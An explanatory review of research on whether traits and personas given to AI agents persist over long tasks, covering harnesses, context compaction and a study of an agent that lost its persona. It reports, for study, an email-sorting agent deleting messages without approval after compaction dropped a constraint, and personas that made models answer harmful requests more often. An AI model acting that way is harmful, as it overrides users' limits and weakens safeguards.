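# Do induced personality traits last through long AI agent tasks?

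## What it means to give an agent a trait and follow it through a task

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task by taking one action after another. People use agents to repair software, research questions on the web and manage calendars. They can also give an agent an induced trait, which is a lasting tendency given to a model on purpose, for instance by telling it to be cautious, blunt or sociable before it starts. A person who asks for a cautious agent presumably wants caution at the hundredth action as much as at the first, but they may not get it. By then the model is reading a lot of text unrelated to caution, and its training has already given it a manner of its own.

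### The agent loop

In an invented example, a coding agent has to fix a failing test in a shop's billing program. Its developer has written in its instructions that it is a cautious engineer who makes small changes and checks each one. The model first outputs a request to run the failing test. It cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the test and adds the error message to the record of the work. The model receives the updated record and outputs a request to open the file that computes sales tax. Next it outputs an edit, then a request to run the test again. This loop continues until the model outputs a reply that contains no tool request, which is shown to the user.

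A step is one model output, including any tool calls in it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. A turn is one exchange with the user and can contain dozens of steps.

The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so at every step the harness sends it the full history again: the instructions, all earlier outputs and tool calls, and all their results (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*). This text is called the context. It begins with the system prompt, a block of instructions that developers train models to give special weight. The line about caution is in the system prompt, so the model receives it in the same words at step 150 as at step 1, but with much more text after it. The system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already runs to several hundred lines before any work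 begins, and every file and error log adds to the context.

The harness determines what the model reads, so changing the harness can alter an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without fixing significantly more bugs. A comparison between a cautious agent and an ordinary one therefore has to use the same harness version for both, or the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of the trait.

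Agent tasks have also become long. Recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the November update from the evaluation organisation METR. Human hours do not convert neatly into steps, but *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averages 154 rounds of the loop and 8 million tokens per problem on a set of software tasks.

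A model can read only a limited amount at once, and its reasoning tends to get worse as the context grows, even when everything still fits. Harnesses deal with both problems by compaction, which means replacing earlier context with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness has a model summarise the record once the context passes some threshold, such as 95% of the limit. The agent then works from the summary, and the model no longer receives anything the summary omits. The next compaction starts from a text that includes the previous summary, so omissions can accumulate.

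How much compaction loses depends on the material. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. One line about caution is far easier to keep than 15,000 items, so the result does not imply that trait instructions usually vanish. It does show that a summariser can lose information even when told that the information will be needed.

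Where the instruction appears therefore matters. In the agents that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the harness puts the system prompt at the start of every model call. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Codex also reinserts its initial context when it compacts in the middle of a turn. A trait stated in either place should survive intact. If the user asked for caution in an ordinary message early in the run, whether that request survives depends on what the summary includes.

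### Traits and the default assistant

Many studies induce traits from the Big Five, a standard model in personality psychology that describes people on five scales: openness (curiosity and interest in new things), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and distress). Researchers can induce either end of a scale, such as high or low agreeableness. Caution overlaps with conscientiousness but is not one of the five. Other studies assign a persona, a whole character or identity that may combine several traits.

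The simplest way to induce a trait is a prompt. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, used sentences such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public." Another method uses a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Adding the vector during processing strengthens or weakens a trait. The remaining method is training, which adjusts the model's parameters, typically on examples of the wanted behaviour, so that the model shows the trait without being instructed to.

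An agent without an induced trait still has a character. After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to respond as a helpful assistant, and it behaves as this default assistant unless someone assigns it another persona. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of personality stability, found that each system it covered had a reproducible trait profile under neutral conditions, with low to moderate neuroticism in all of them. But the scores changed when the model was placed in a described location, such as a bar, or presented with an event, and agent systems showed pronounced instability in task-related traits. The default assistant may therefore behave differently late in a task, and any measure of how an induced trait fades has to allow for that.

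### Three measures of a trait

To find out whether the coding agent is still cautious at step 100, a researcher could give it a personality questionnaire, or have a person or another model rate how cautious its messages sound. They could also look at its actions, such as the share of edits it tests, the tools it chooses, and whether it backs up files before deleting them.

These measures can give different results. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. They derived six behavioural factors, including "planful" and "energetic", from the actions and wording in those records, and models differed consistently on them. The factors were almost unrelated to the models' questionnaire answers. Their correlations with self-reported Big Five scores averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and even extraversion and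 "energetic", which should be related, correlated at only 0.07. The study measured the models' native tendencies, so it doesn't show whether an induced trait affects actions, but it is a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as evidence about tool calls.

Ratings of style have a different weakness, because they depend on the rater's judgment. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to score how well chatbots stayed in character, and checked it against 250 ratings by one of the paper's authors. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is adequate for detecting a large change averaged over many replies, but less reliable for detecting a small one.

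Newsham and Prince measured an agent's choices by giving it a to-do list for a working day and having it repeatedly pick the next item until the list was empty. They ran this on 500 schedules for each trait and recorded how far each item moved up or down the order, compared with runs that had no trait statement. This test is closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, but the model only had to name the next item, which is much simpler than repairing a billing program.

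### The trait effect

Whichever measure a researcher picks, watching the cautious agent alone is not enough. The quantity of interest is the trait effect, the difference at a given step between an agent with the trait and the same agent without it:

E(t) = average behaviour with the trait at step t − average behaviour without it at step t

The share of the effect that remains is E(t)/E(1). It is 1 when the trait makes as much difference as it did at the start and 0 when it makes none.

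The following numbers are invented. Early in the task the cautious agent tests 80% of its edits and the default agent tests 40%. Late in the task the cautious agent tests only 50%. Whether it has lost its trait depends entirely on the other agent:

| | Cautious agent | Default agent | Trait effect | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 100% |
| Late, outcome A | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 12.5% |
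| Late, outcome B | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 100% |

In outcome A, the cautious agent has moved most of the way to the default assistant's behaviour, so the trait has nearly gone. This is called reversion. In outcome B, both agents test much less than they did earlier, perhaps because the late edits are trivial, but the trait makes as much difference as before. Both outcomes involve drift, which means any change in behaviour over a run. Researchers who followed only the cautious agent could not tell the two outcomes apart.

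The effect can also shrink without the cautious agent reverting, because the default agent becomes more careful. If a serious bug turns up late and the default agent starts testing 75% of its edits while the cautious agent still tests 80%, the effect is 5 points.

At step 1 the coding agent has not edited anything, so in practice E(1) has to be an average over an early stretch of many runs. If this early effect is small, dividing by it gives unstable results. Step numbers can also be misleading. A cautious agent that tests everything takes more steps, so its step 100 may correspond to the default agent's step 60, and the default agent may have finished by step 150. It is often fairer to compare the agents at the same stage of the work than at the same step number.

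### How early choices carry a trait forward

A large effect late in the task may come from the agent's own earlier output rather than directly from the original instruction. Suppose that at step 5 the cautious agent writes a plan with a test after every edit and saves it to a file. By step 100 the context contains that plan, about thirty edits each followed by a test, and the agent's own messages about proceeding carefully. The most natural way to continue this record is to test the next edit too, and the model might do so even if someone deleted the line about caution from the system prompt.

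This carry-over happens because the harness feeds every output and tool result back to the model at the next step. It can also work against a trait, because if the agent slips into the default assistant's manner for twenty steps, the model reads those steps too. Compaction also affects what carries over, since a summary may keep the plan but drop the careful tone, while files on disk remain unchanged.

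In Newsham and Prince's experiment, the prompt at each decision began with the trait statement and also listed the tasks the agent had already completed, in the order it had chosen them. A consistent pattern of choices could come from either the statement or the list, which makes the two influences hard to separate. To separate them, an experimenter could give the cautious agent's record to a model without the trait statement, give the default agent's record to a model with it, and see which model behaves more cautiously.

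### Questioning a copy or watching the run

Researchers also differ in how they measure a trait late in a task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, with and without an assigned character. They copied each conversation up to ten evenly spaced points, from empty to complete, and asked the same test questions at the end of each copy. The questions never entered the original conversation, so they could not affect what came later. Because the questions were always the same, any change in the answers had to come from the preceding conversation.

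Asking a personality question in the middle of a bug fix loses some realism. It interrupts the work, and the answer may reveal more about how the model responds to interruptions than about its next edit. Watching the run itself avoids this, since the tests the agent runs are behaviour its user cares about, but the kind of work changes as the run gets longer. Early steps tend to involve reading and planning, and later ones editing and cleaning up, so a fall in testing could come from the change in work or from the length of the run. A branch can instead offer a choice of action, such as whether to make the same risky edit at steps 10, 50 and 100. For a coding agent, this means copying the files as well as the context, which is more work than adding a question to a chat.

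### Four views

Existing findings support four views of what happens to a trait over a long task:

- Traits fade as the context grows and the default assistant returns, which is what Luz de Araujo and colleagues concluded from their conversations and how *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work on personas.
- Traits hold for as long as the instruction stays in place, whether in the system prompt or in an anchor, a text that states the trait again during the run.
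- The working context of an agent, with its code, tool results and task instructions, changes the agent's manner early on, so that length adds little afterwards.
- The task and the model limit what a trait can change in the first place, so that a weak effect at step 100 may have been just as weak at step 1.

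## The view that traits fade and the default assistant returns

On this view, an induced persona weakens as the context grows, and the model returns to the default assistant's behaviour rather than adopting a third manner or becoming inconsistent. The case for this rests largely on an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who tested the same models with and without a persona over conversations longer than almost any that real users have.

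### Eight characters, 102 rounds

The experiment covered seven models from 2025: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt described one of eight fictional characters in a paragraph and told the model to speak from that character's perspective and never reveal that it was an AI. The characters included Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*; the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt; and HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001*. The prompt stayed at the start of the context throughout. The researchers also ran each model without a persona as a baseline.

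Each version took part in two kinds of conversation. In interviews, the user sent the character 102 questions and remarks about its own life, such as "What is a fear you've overcome?" In task conversations, the user sent 102 messages that real people had written to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe, a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon or an explanation of the difference between Python and R. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time, which made 36 long conversations per model. Each conversation had 102 rounds of one message and one reply, and no tool calls.

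A judge model scored the replies in these conversations for the character's knowledge and style, and for slips such as mentioning being a language model. The other measures came from the test questions, which the researchers put to copies of the conversations about every 11 rounds. Some questions were about the Big Five traits and others about the character's history. The tests also included general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, and tasks with exact constraints, such as using four different conjunctions. The last set had 450 requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful, like "How do I kill a python script?", and the researchers counted how many the model refused.

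### How the characters changed

In the task conversations, replies were significantly less in character by round 7 than at the start, and they never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. The gap between the two kinds of conversation was significant from round 14 on.

The Big Five scores are the most direct evidence on the second claim. The models answered open questions, and the judge rated the answers on each of the five scales. As the conversations grew, the scores moved away from the character's reference profile and towards those of the same model without a persona, especially in the task conversations. The distance between persona and baseline, which roughly corresponds to the trait effect E(t), therefore shrank. At least part of this change came from the persona versions, since they also drifted away from their own characters, though the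 baseline could have moved too.

The researchers also looked for combinations of words that set persona answers apart from baseline ones. For Gaston, one such pattern was his name together with "fights", while baseline answers contained phrases like "As an AI". Over the conversation, persona patterns became rarer and baseline patterns became more common. By the last round, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%), so the characters had faded considerably but not disappeared.

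The other measures are less uniform. The table also shows how often the judge model's score exactly matched a human rater's.

| Measure | Interview conversations | Task conversations | Judge matches human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | Falls, significantly only in the final rounds | Falls significantly from round 7 | 64% |
| Big Five distance from baseline | Shrinks | Shrinks further | 62% |
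| Answers about the character's life | Get worse | Get worse, to a similar degree | 72% |
| General instructions | Improve to the baseline's level | Improve, then get worse, as the baseline also does | 58% |
| Exact constraints | Fluctuate | Get worse | Scored by a script |
| Refusing harmful requests | Rises | Rises, but less | 98% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Rises | Falls | 98% |

The judge's most reliable scores are those for refusal. At the start, models with a persona answered harmful requests more often than the baseline did. Late in the conversations, they refused about as often as the baseline, or more often. Gemma 3 in the role of Lestat gave a clear example of the default assistant returning. After 102 interview rounds, it answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant", although its system prompt had forbidden that admission.

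But refusals don't closely follow the fading of the characters. Refusals of harmful requests rose more in the interviews, where the characters held up better. Refusals of harmless requests rose in the interviews and fell in the task conversations. If a general shift towards the default assistant explained both the fading and the refusals, refusals should have risen most where the characters faded most. Some refusals are also in character. After 102 rounds, Gemini in the role of Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying that Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

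The two instruction-following measures add little evidence for reversion. On general instructions, the models with personas caught up with the baseline, as expected if traits fade. But that result depends on a judge that chose the better of two answers and agreed with the human rater 58% of the time, when guessing would give about half. On exact constraints, the persona and baseline models converged late in the task conversations because the baseline got worse, which is not evidence of reversion.

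### Why requests for help speed the loss

Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of conversation to what the user requests in each message. In an interview, the user wants to hear from the character, so each answer adds another passage in the character's voice to the context. A request for a recipe can be answered without that voice. After thirty plain answers to such requests, the context looks like an ordinary assistant's chat with a character description at the top. The researchers also suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description, a version of the idea that models attend less to the system prompt over time.

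Their list of messages suggests another cause. Several of the task messages address the model as a machine: "Who made you?", "What can you do?", "What data can you access?" Others ask about today's weather, which a chatbot without live data can hardly answer without explaining what it is. Once the model answers one of these truthfully, the context contains a statement that it is an AI, and the model rereads that statement in every later round. The interviews contain nothing similar, and they open and close by addressing the character by name. The two kinds of conversation therefore differ in more than whether they include a task. Some of the faster loss may come from these messages, which an agent doing work such as repairing a billing program would seldom receive.

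Separate evidence suggests that ordinary work keeps a model close to its default manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations along a direction that runs from the default assistant towards other personas. The models had no assigned character, and a second model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the activations stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved well outside it, though nobody had asked the models to leave the default. These results fit the idea that task requests favour the default assistant, but they also mean that long conversations don't always lead there.

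A full context window cannot explain the fading. The longest conversations ranged from about 60,000 tokens for the smaller Nemotron model to 110,000 for the smaller Qwen, while the models could read between 131,000 and a million. Gemini's longest conversation took up less than 9% of its window. The model therefore always received the character description. (Software can also lose the description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites a bug report that the coding agent Claude Code does not restore custom system prompts when a user resumes a session.) The difference between the two kinds of conversation remained when the researchers compared them at equal numbers of tokens, so the task conversations were not worse merely because they contained more text. Length may still do harm below the limit, because both kinds of conversation lost some of the character as they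 grew.

### From fictional characters to working agents

Each character combines several traits, and most of these eight are very different from a helpful assistant, with descriptions that include words such as conceited, manipulative and paranoid. A cautious engineer is much closer to the model's default, which leaves less room for reversion but also makes the initial trait effect smaller. The Big Five results are averages over five scales and eight characters, so someone who wants to induce a single trait can't tell from them whether, for example, low agreeableness fades faster than high extraversion.

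Many of the task messages also have nothing to do with the character. Gaston's description doesn't cover how he would explain the workings of a kidney, so a model that explains them plainly may be responding sensibly rather than losing its persona. This affects the comparison between tasks and interviews more than the decline over time, because the researchers shuffled the messages, so a given request could come early in one conversation and late in the other. But they used only two orders per conversation, so the shuffling may not have evened out every difference.

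The tasks in these conversations were unlike an agent's work. Each was complete after one reply, and the next message usually changed the subject. An agent fixing a bug has one goal for the whole run, and its context fills with files, error messages and its own tool calls. It also makes choices with consequences, such as whether to test an edit, which the conversations did not include. This gap is common in the field. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark for personas in long decision tasks, notes that existing evaluations mainly measure how accurately or plausibly a model imitates people, or how well it predicts the next step. They mostly leave open whether different personas lead to stable, distinguishable series of decisions in the same changing environment.

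Luz de Araujo and colleagues also sorted the models into three size classes and found that larger ones lost significantly less between the first and last rounds in staying in character, in Big Five scores and in answers about the character's life. Even the largest models showed significant losses. The trend gives some reason to expect slower fading in newer and larger models, but later experiments still found fading in newer models.

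### Self-ratings and observers' ratings

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, induced something closer to a single trait. They told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to be a person with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. In each of 1,370 conversations, a model talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed a 12-item questionnaire about itself, and three judge models rated the conversation so far on the observer's version of the same questionnaire.

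Both ratings run from 0 to 36. Subtracting the observers' rating of the model without a persona gives the observed trait effect:

| Persona | Self-rating, turns 6 and 18 | Observers' rating, turns 6 and 18 | Observed trait effect, turns 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2, 28.4 | 17.5, 14.0 | 16.1, 12.2 |
| Moderate | 16.8, 16.8 | 13.2, 10.8 | 11.8, 9.0 |
| Low | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3 | −1.3, −1.5 |
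| None | 14.9, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.8 | – |

According to the observers, the high and moderate personas each kept about 76% of their turn-6 effect by turn 18. Nearly all of the loss came from changes in the persona versions, since the version without a persona hardly changed. This supports reversion, but over a far shorter conversation than the 102 rounds. The low persona had almost no effect to lose, because a default assistant already shows few symptoms.

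The self-ratings barely moved, so on their own they would have suggested that the persona lasted. This is probably in part because the persona description is still in the context when the model fills in the questionnaire, and the model can answer from it. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to how strong the persona is. Models without a persona gave themselves 14.9, not far below the 16.8 of the moderate persona, while observers saw a large difference between the two (1.4 against 13.2). A stable self-rating is therefore weak evidence that a trait has lasted, since it can miss fading that a user would notice. The Big Five scores reported by Luz de Araujo and colleagues did change, but this does not conflict with the stable self-ratings, because those scores came from a judge's reading of free answers and so are more like observers' ratings.

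The observers' ratings also have problems. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms were less likely to come up, that the bland partner may have discouraged symptoms, and that judges may rate a long text differently from a short one. Agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five psychologists agreed closely with the judges' ratings, but they read 20 one-off descriptions of a workday, not late stretches of conversation. Fading also varied by model, and for the high persona, GPT 5.1's score fell by 5.5 points while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.6.

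The same group then ran a larger follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), with nearly 9,000 conversations across two experiments, some scripted and some not. According to the group's later work, models keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked directly, but show it less in their unprompted behaviour in open conversation.

The later *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Its judges read only the latest four messages at each check, which addressed the worry about longer texts. The model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. The conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. On a scale from 0 to 54, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 after the first four messages to 7.6 at the end. It dropped about 8 points between the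 fourth and eighth messages, then about 2.4 points every four messages.

The loss was faster than in the interviews with fictional characters, even though the student was also talking about their own life. Talking about the persona evidently doesn't always preserve it. But the two studies measured different things. A character's voice can show in any answer, while a symptom score depends on the student mentioning or displaying symptoms in those four messages, and there are fewer occasions to do so when there is little left to discuss. The experiment had no version without a persona, so we can't tell how much of the fall was reversion to the default assistant and how much came from the course of the conversation.

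One of its comparisons narrows this down. Leins and colleagues kept the persona in the system prompt throughout both conditions, but in one they also repeated its full text to the model three times during the conversation, each time for a single reply. With these reminders, scores still fell, but more slowly, ending at 13.2 instead of 7.6. The setting and kind of partner were the same, so the students could have shown more symptoms late in the chat than they did without reminders, and the course of the conversation cannot account for the whole decline.

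## The view that traits hold while the instruction stays in place

On this view, a trait lasts as long as the model keeps receiving the text that states it, and apparent decay is often a fault in the harness. When an agent stops behaving as its developer asked, the model may have stopped following the instruction, or it may have stopped receiving it. The best evidence is *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, in which David Fraile Navarro traced one agent's loss of its persona to missing input and then reproduced the loss at will.

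### The agent called Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. Its harness was a customised version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents. At intervals the harness sent an automatic message, called a heartbeat, prompting the agent to check whether anything needed attention. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed acknowledgement.

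In February 2026, after a series of these checks, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent wrote about Paul as if he were someone else and denied that it could message the user on Discord. The user answered, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent's next reply was in Paul's voice again.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that a long run of near-identical automatic exchanges had displaced the persona, much as plain answers to requests seemed to do in the conversations studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. To test this, Fraile Navarro rebuilt the session with the same model version, the original heartbeat message, the tool outputs and the history, and kept the persona in the system prompt throughout. The agent never failed in 46 tests, even when it received the recovered conversation word for word, so repetition alone could not explain the incident. The persona may still slip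 occasionally, since a true failure rate of 5% would produce 46 clean results about 9% of the time.

This happened because of how the harness started Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent through which it ran the model. The harness appended Paul's persona to Claude Code's own system prompt in the command that opened a session, but not in the commands that resumed one. Every later heartbeat and user message therefore ran on Claude Code's prompt alone, though the conversation history stayed in the context. The missing text also included the heartbeat instructions and the information about Discord, which may partly explain why the agent denied having access.

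Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the software sent to the model in a two-turn session. The system prompt was 44,654 characters long on the first turn and 27,478 on the second, and the second request still included the 21 earlier messages. OpenClaw worked this way by default at the time. On the *CLI backends* page of its documentation for version 2026.2.5, the setting for when to send the system prompt to Claude Code is "first". The developers presumably expected Claude Code to remember the appended text between turns, but it did not.

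### Dropping the persona and restoring it

The main experiment compared sessions that received the persona on every turn with sessions that received it only on the first turn, as had happened in the incident. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the heartbeat acknowledgement, if the agent did not recognise that the user was talking to it on Discord, or if the agent treated Paul as someone else. A judge model from a different family scored the last two criteria and was not told which version it was reading. A human coder, also blind to the version, agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the Discord failures and 0.80 for identity).

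| Heartbeats | Persona every turn: any failure | Persona first turn only: any failure | First turn only: treats Paul as someone else | First turn only: bare acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In total, none of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 sessions without it. The samples are small, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

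More heartbeats did not raise the failure rate. This is weaker evidence against gradual loss than it seems, because 10 of 10 sessions had already failed after a single heartbeat, so the rate could not rise. The sessions that kept the persona are more informative, since gradual loss would have shown up there. They showed none, although only five of them ran to 15 heartbeats.

The number of heartbeats did change what a failure looked like. After one heartbeat, half the agents answered the user's greeting with only the fixed acknowledgement, while after 15, all of them explained that the message was meant for Paul. The harness at the time removed the acknowledgement from the start and end of each reply and dropped any reply that was then empty. Fraile Navarro calculated that 9 of the 37 failed replies would have been dropped, leaving the user with no answer.

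The agent did not always fail when it lost the persona text. In a follow-up, it had a conversation with a human that was full of references to its persona, and then received the user's greeting on a turn without the persona in the system prompt. The agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 such sessions, but it did in 8 of 10 sessions where the greeting followed only a single heartbeat (a status check and an acknowledgement). This is the carry-over described earlier. A warm exchange between Paul and a friend gives the model Paul's voice to continue, which a heartbeat barely does.

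The human conversation differed from the heartbeat both in who was talking and in how much it said about Paul, so the comparison doesn't show that automation itself caused the difference. The user's greeting also came on the first turn without the persona instruction. The conversation history maintained the persona for that one turn, but an agent running overnight would need it to do so for hundreds.

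When Fraile Navarro had the harness include the persona again on the turn with the user's greeting, the agent answered as Paul in all 10 sessions. It also did so in another 10 sessions where the restored prompt lacked the explicit label naming Discord as the channel, so its return to the persona did not depend on that label. In five further sessions, the harness included the persona on the first turn, left it out on the second and restored it on the third. In all five, the agent treated Paul as someone else on the second turn and spoke as Paul on the third.

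Those five sessions are the strongest evidence for the view, because the history barely changed between the last two turns. By the final turn, the history also included the agent's statement that Paul was someone else, which should have made recovery harder. If the growing context had eroded the persona, restoring one block of text would probably not have brought it back immediately.

### Information about Paul and speaking as Paul

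After the harness dropped the persona, the context still contained information about Paul, including his name and earlier messages, so the model could have answered questions about him. But it no longer meant Paul when it said "I". Fraile Navarro calls a persona "represented" when information about it is available in the context and "enacted" when the model speaks as that persona.

An agent can hold a normal conversation without revealing which identity it speaks from. In the standard test, the user's greeting addressed Paul by name. When Fraile Navarro removed the name, none of 10 agents without the persona in their system prompt treated Paul as someone else, and their replies seemed normal. But all 10 identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were, so the name in the greeting had exposed the change in identity rather than caused it.

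This casts some doubt on the 20 sessions that followed a human conversation. Nobody asked the agents in those sessions who they were, and some that replied smoothly might have given Claude's name if asked.

Fraile Navarro sent the 37 failed sessions the same contradiction that had seemed to make the agent recover in the original incident. Only 13 returned to normal conversation, and some of the other agents treated the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul that did not concern them. In a separate test, the user asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona on every turn.

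The exact counts depend on how one reads the answers. Agents with the persona tended to mention the model as well, as in "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood", and coders disagreed about whether that counted as Paul. Under the original scoring rules, the figures were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 with the planned judge, but other judge models put the second figure as low as 6 of 17. After seeing this disagreement, Fraile Navarro wrote new rules based on which identity the answer placed first, and three judge models then agreed on every answer. The two groups also differed clearly under the original rules, whichever judge scored them, which matters because rules written after the fact deserve some suspicion.

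It is less clear which identity replaced Paul. The answers could show a return to the default assistant, since the model learned the name "Claude" in training. But the agents were also still reading Claude Code's system prompt, and may have been following the only identity instruction they had left. *Modifying system prompts*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends a custom prompt for any agent that shouldn't present itself as Claude Code, which implies that the standard prompt supplies an identity. Repeating the experiment with no identity in the remaining prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

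### The same fault in other software

Besides Paul's case and the Claude Code report mentioned earlier, Fraile Navarro cites user reports of the same kind of loss in the standard version of OpenClaw and in pi, another coding agent. The OpenClaw report, made three months after the incident, described resumed sessions that ran as generic Claude instead of the identity the user had defined. These reports show that the fault can occur in several programs, but they don't show how often it is the reason an agent loses its persona.

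The fix is to resend the persona on every turn. Each time the harness calls the model, it puts the same text at the head of the context, so the model always receives exactly one copy. A reminder, such as the short one that researchers have tested in coding sessions, adds another copy further down. OpenClaw made resending the persona its default and kept the old behaviour as an option. A July 2026 version of its documentation still used the old setting in an example for people connecting other programs, so anyone who copied that example may have the same fault.

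Claude Code has also changed since then. According to Anthropic, it now records the system prompt when a session begins and keeps sending that version until the next compaction. Until then, this should protect a persona that the developer supplied only once. If the harness leaves the persona out of later commands, the persona may still be lost at the first compaction, when Claude Code starts using the last prompt it received.

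The recording can also cause the opposite problem by blocking a change that the developer wants. If a developer notices that an agent is too reckless and adds a line about caution to the system prompt, the new line will have no effect when the session resumes, because the model still receives the old text. Anthropic advises developers to put such changes in the next message instead. OpenClaw switched the recording off so that resumed turns would receive the current instructions, according to the October 2026 version of its *CLI backends*. However, any change to the prompt can then force the model to process the earlier context again, which takes time and money.

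A trait that the user requested in an ordinary message has none of this protection from compaction, and Anthropic notes that instructions there also carry slightly less weight than in the system prompt. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents had three rules to follow during a set of programming tasks. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents' task scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only whether the code worked would have missed the loss. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about what to leave alone or how to work, which would include a request for caution, six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

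In one example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was sorting a user's email under a standing constraint. The compaction summary left out the constraint and described the job as deleting promotional messages and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted 10 emails without approval. In coding sessions, no compaction method in the study kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that real users had written.

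Both studies tested rules rather than traits. A rule such as "ask before deleting" applies to one kind of action, while a trait such as caution can affect many kinds and may persist after the instruction is gone. The studies support only the narrower claim that an agent that stops following an instruction late in a task may no longer have access to it.

### From a persona's name to a trait

The harness fault affects any text in the dropped block, so a line about caution would have vanished along with Paul's name. Fraile Navarro did not measure whether the agent would then have become less cautious. The study recorded which identity the agent claimed and whether it recognised the conversation as its own. It did not compare Paul's warmth, diligence or choices with those of the same agent without the persona, so it provides no estimate of the persona's effect on traits.

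An agent can also lose its assigned identity but keep the assigned traits, or the reverse. On the grading scale in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, a model that calls itself an AI still gets 2 out of 3 if it shows some attributes of its role, and only a model that fully plays the role gets 3. An agent that calls itself Claude could still test every edit because its last thirty edits each came with a test, while an agent that still calls itself Paul could have lost everything else about Paul.

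The work between the persona's first appearance and the test was also very light. A heartbeat is a prompt to look for something to do, and the agent usually replies in one line. Fraile Navarro ran the heartbeats in quick succession, with one model in one type of harness. Fifteen heartbeats put far less pressure on a persona than an afternoon of failing tests and error logs. The 20 clean sessions therefore show that a persona in the system prompt lasts through a short period with little work, and a long debugging run might give a different result.

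### How traits can both hold and fade

Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the character description in the system prompt for all 102 rounds, and their characters still weakened. This contradicts the strongest form of the view, that a trait keeps its full strength for as long as the model receives the instruction.

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes. Removing the persona can switch the agent to another identity within a turn or two, and restoring it can switch the agent back. Fading under a constant prompt is gradual and partial. The model may keep accepting its character's name while its answers sound more and more like the default assistant's. A test that checks only which identity the model claims would miss most of this fading.

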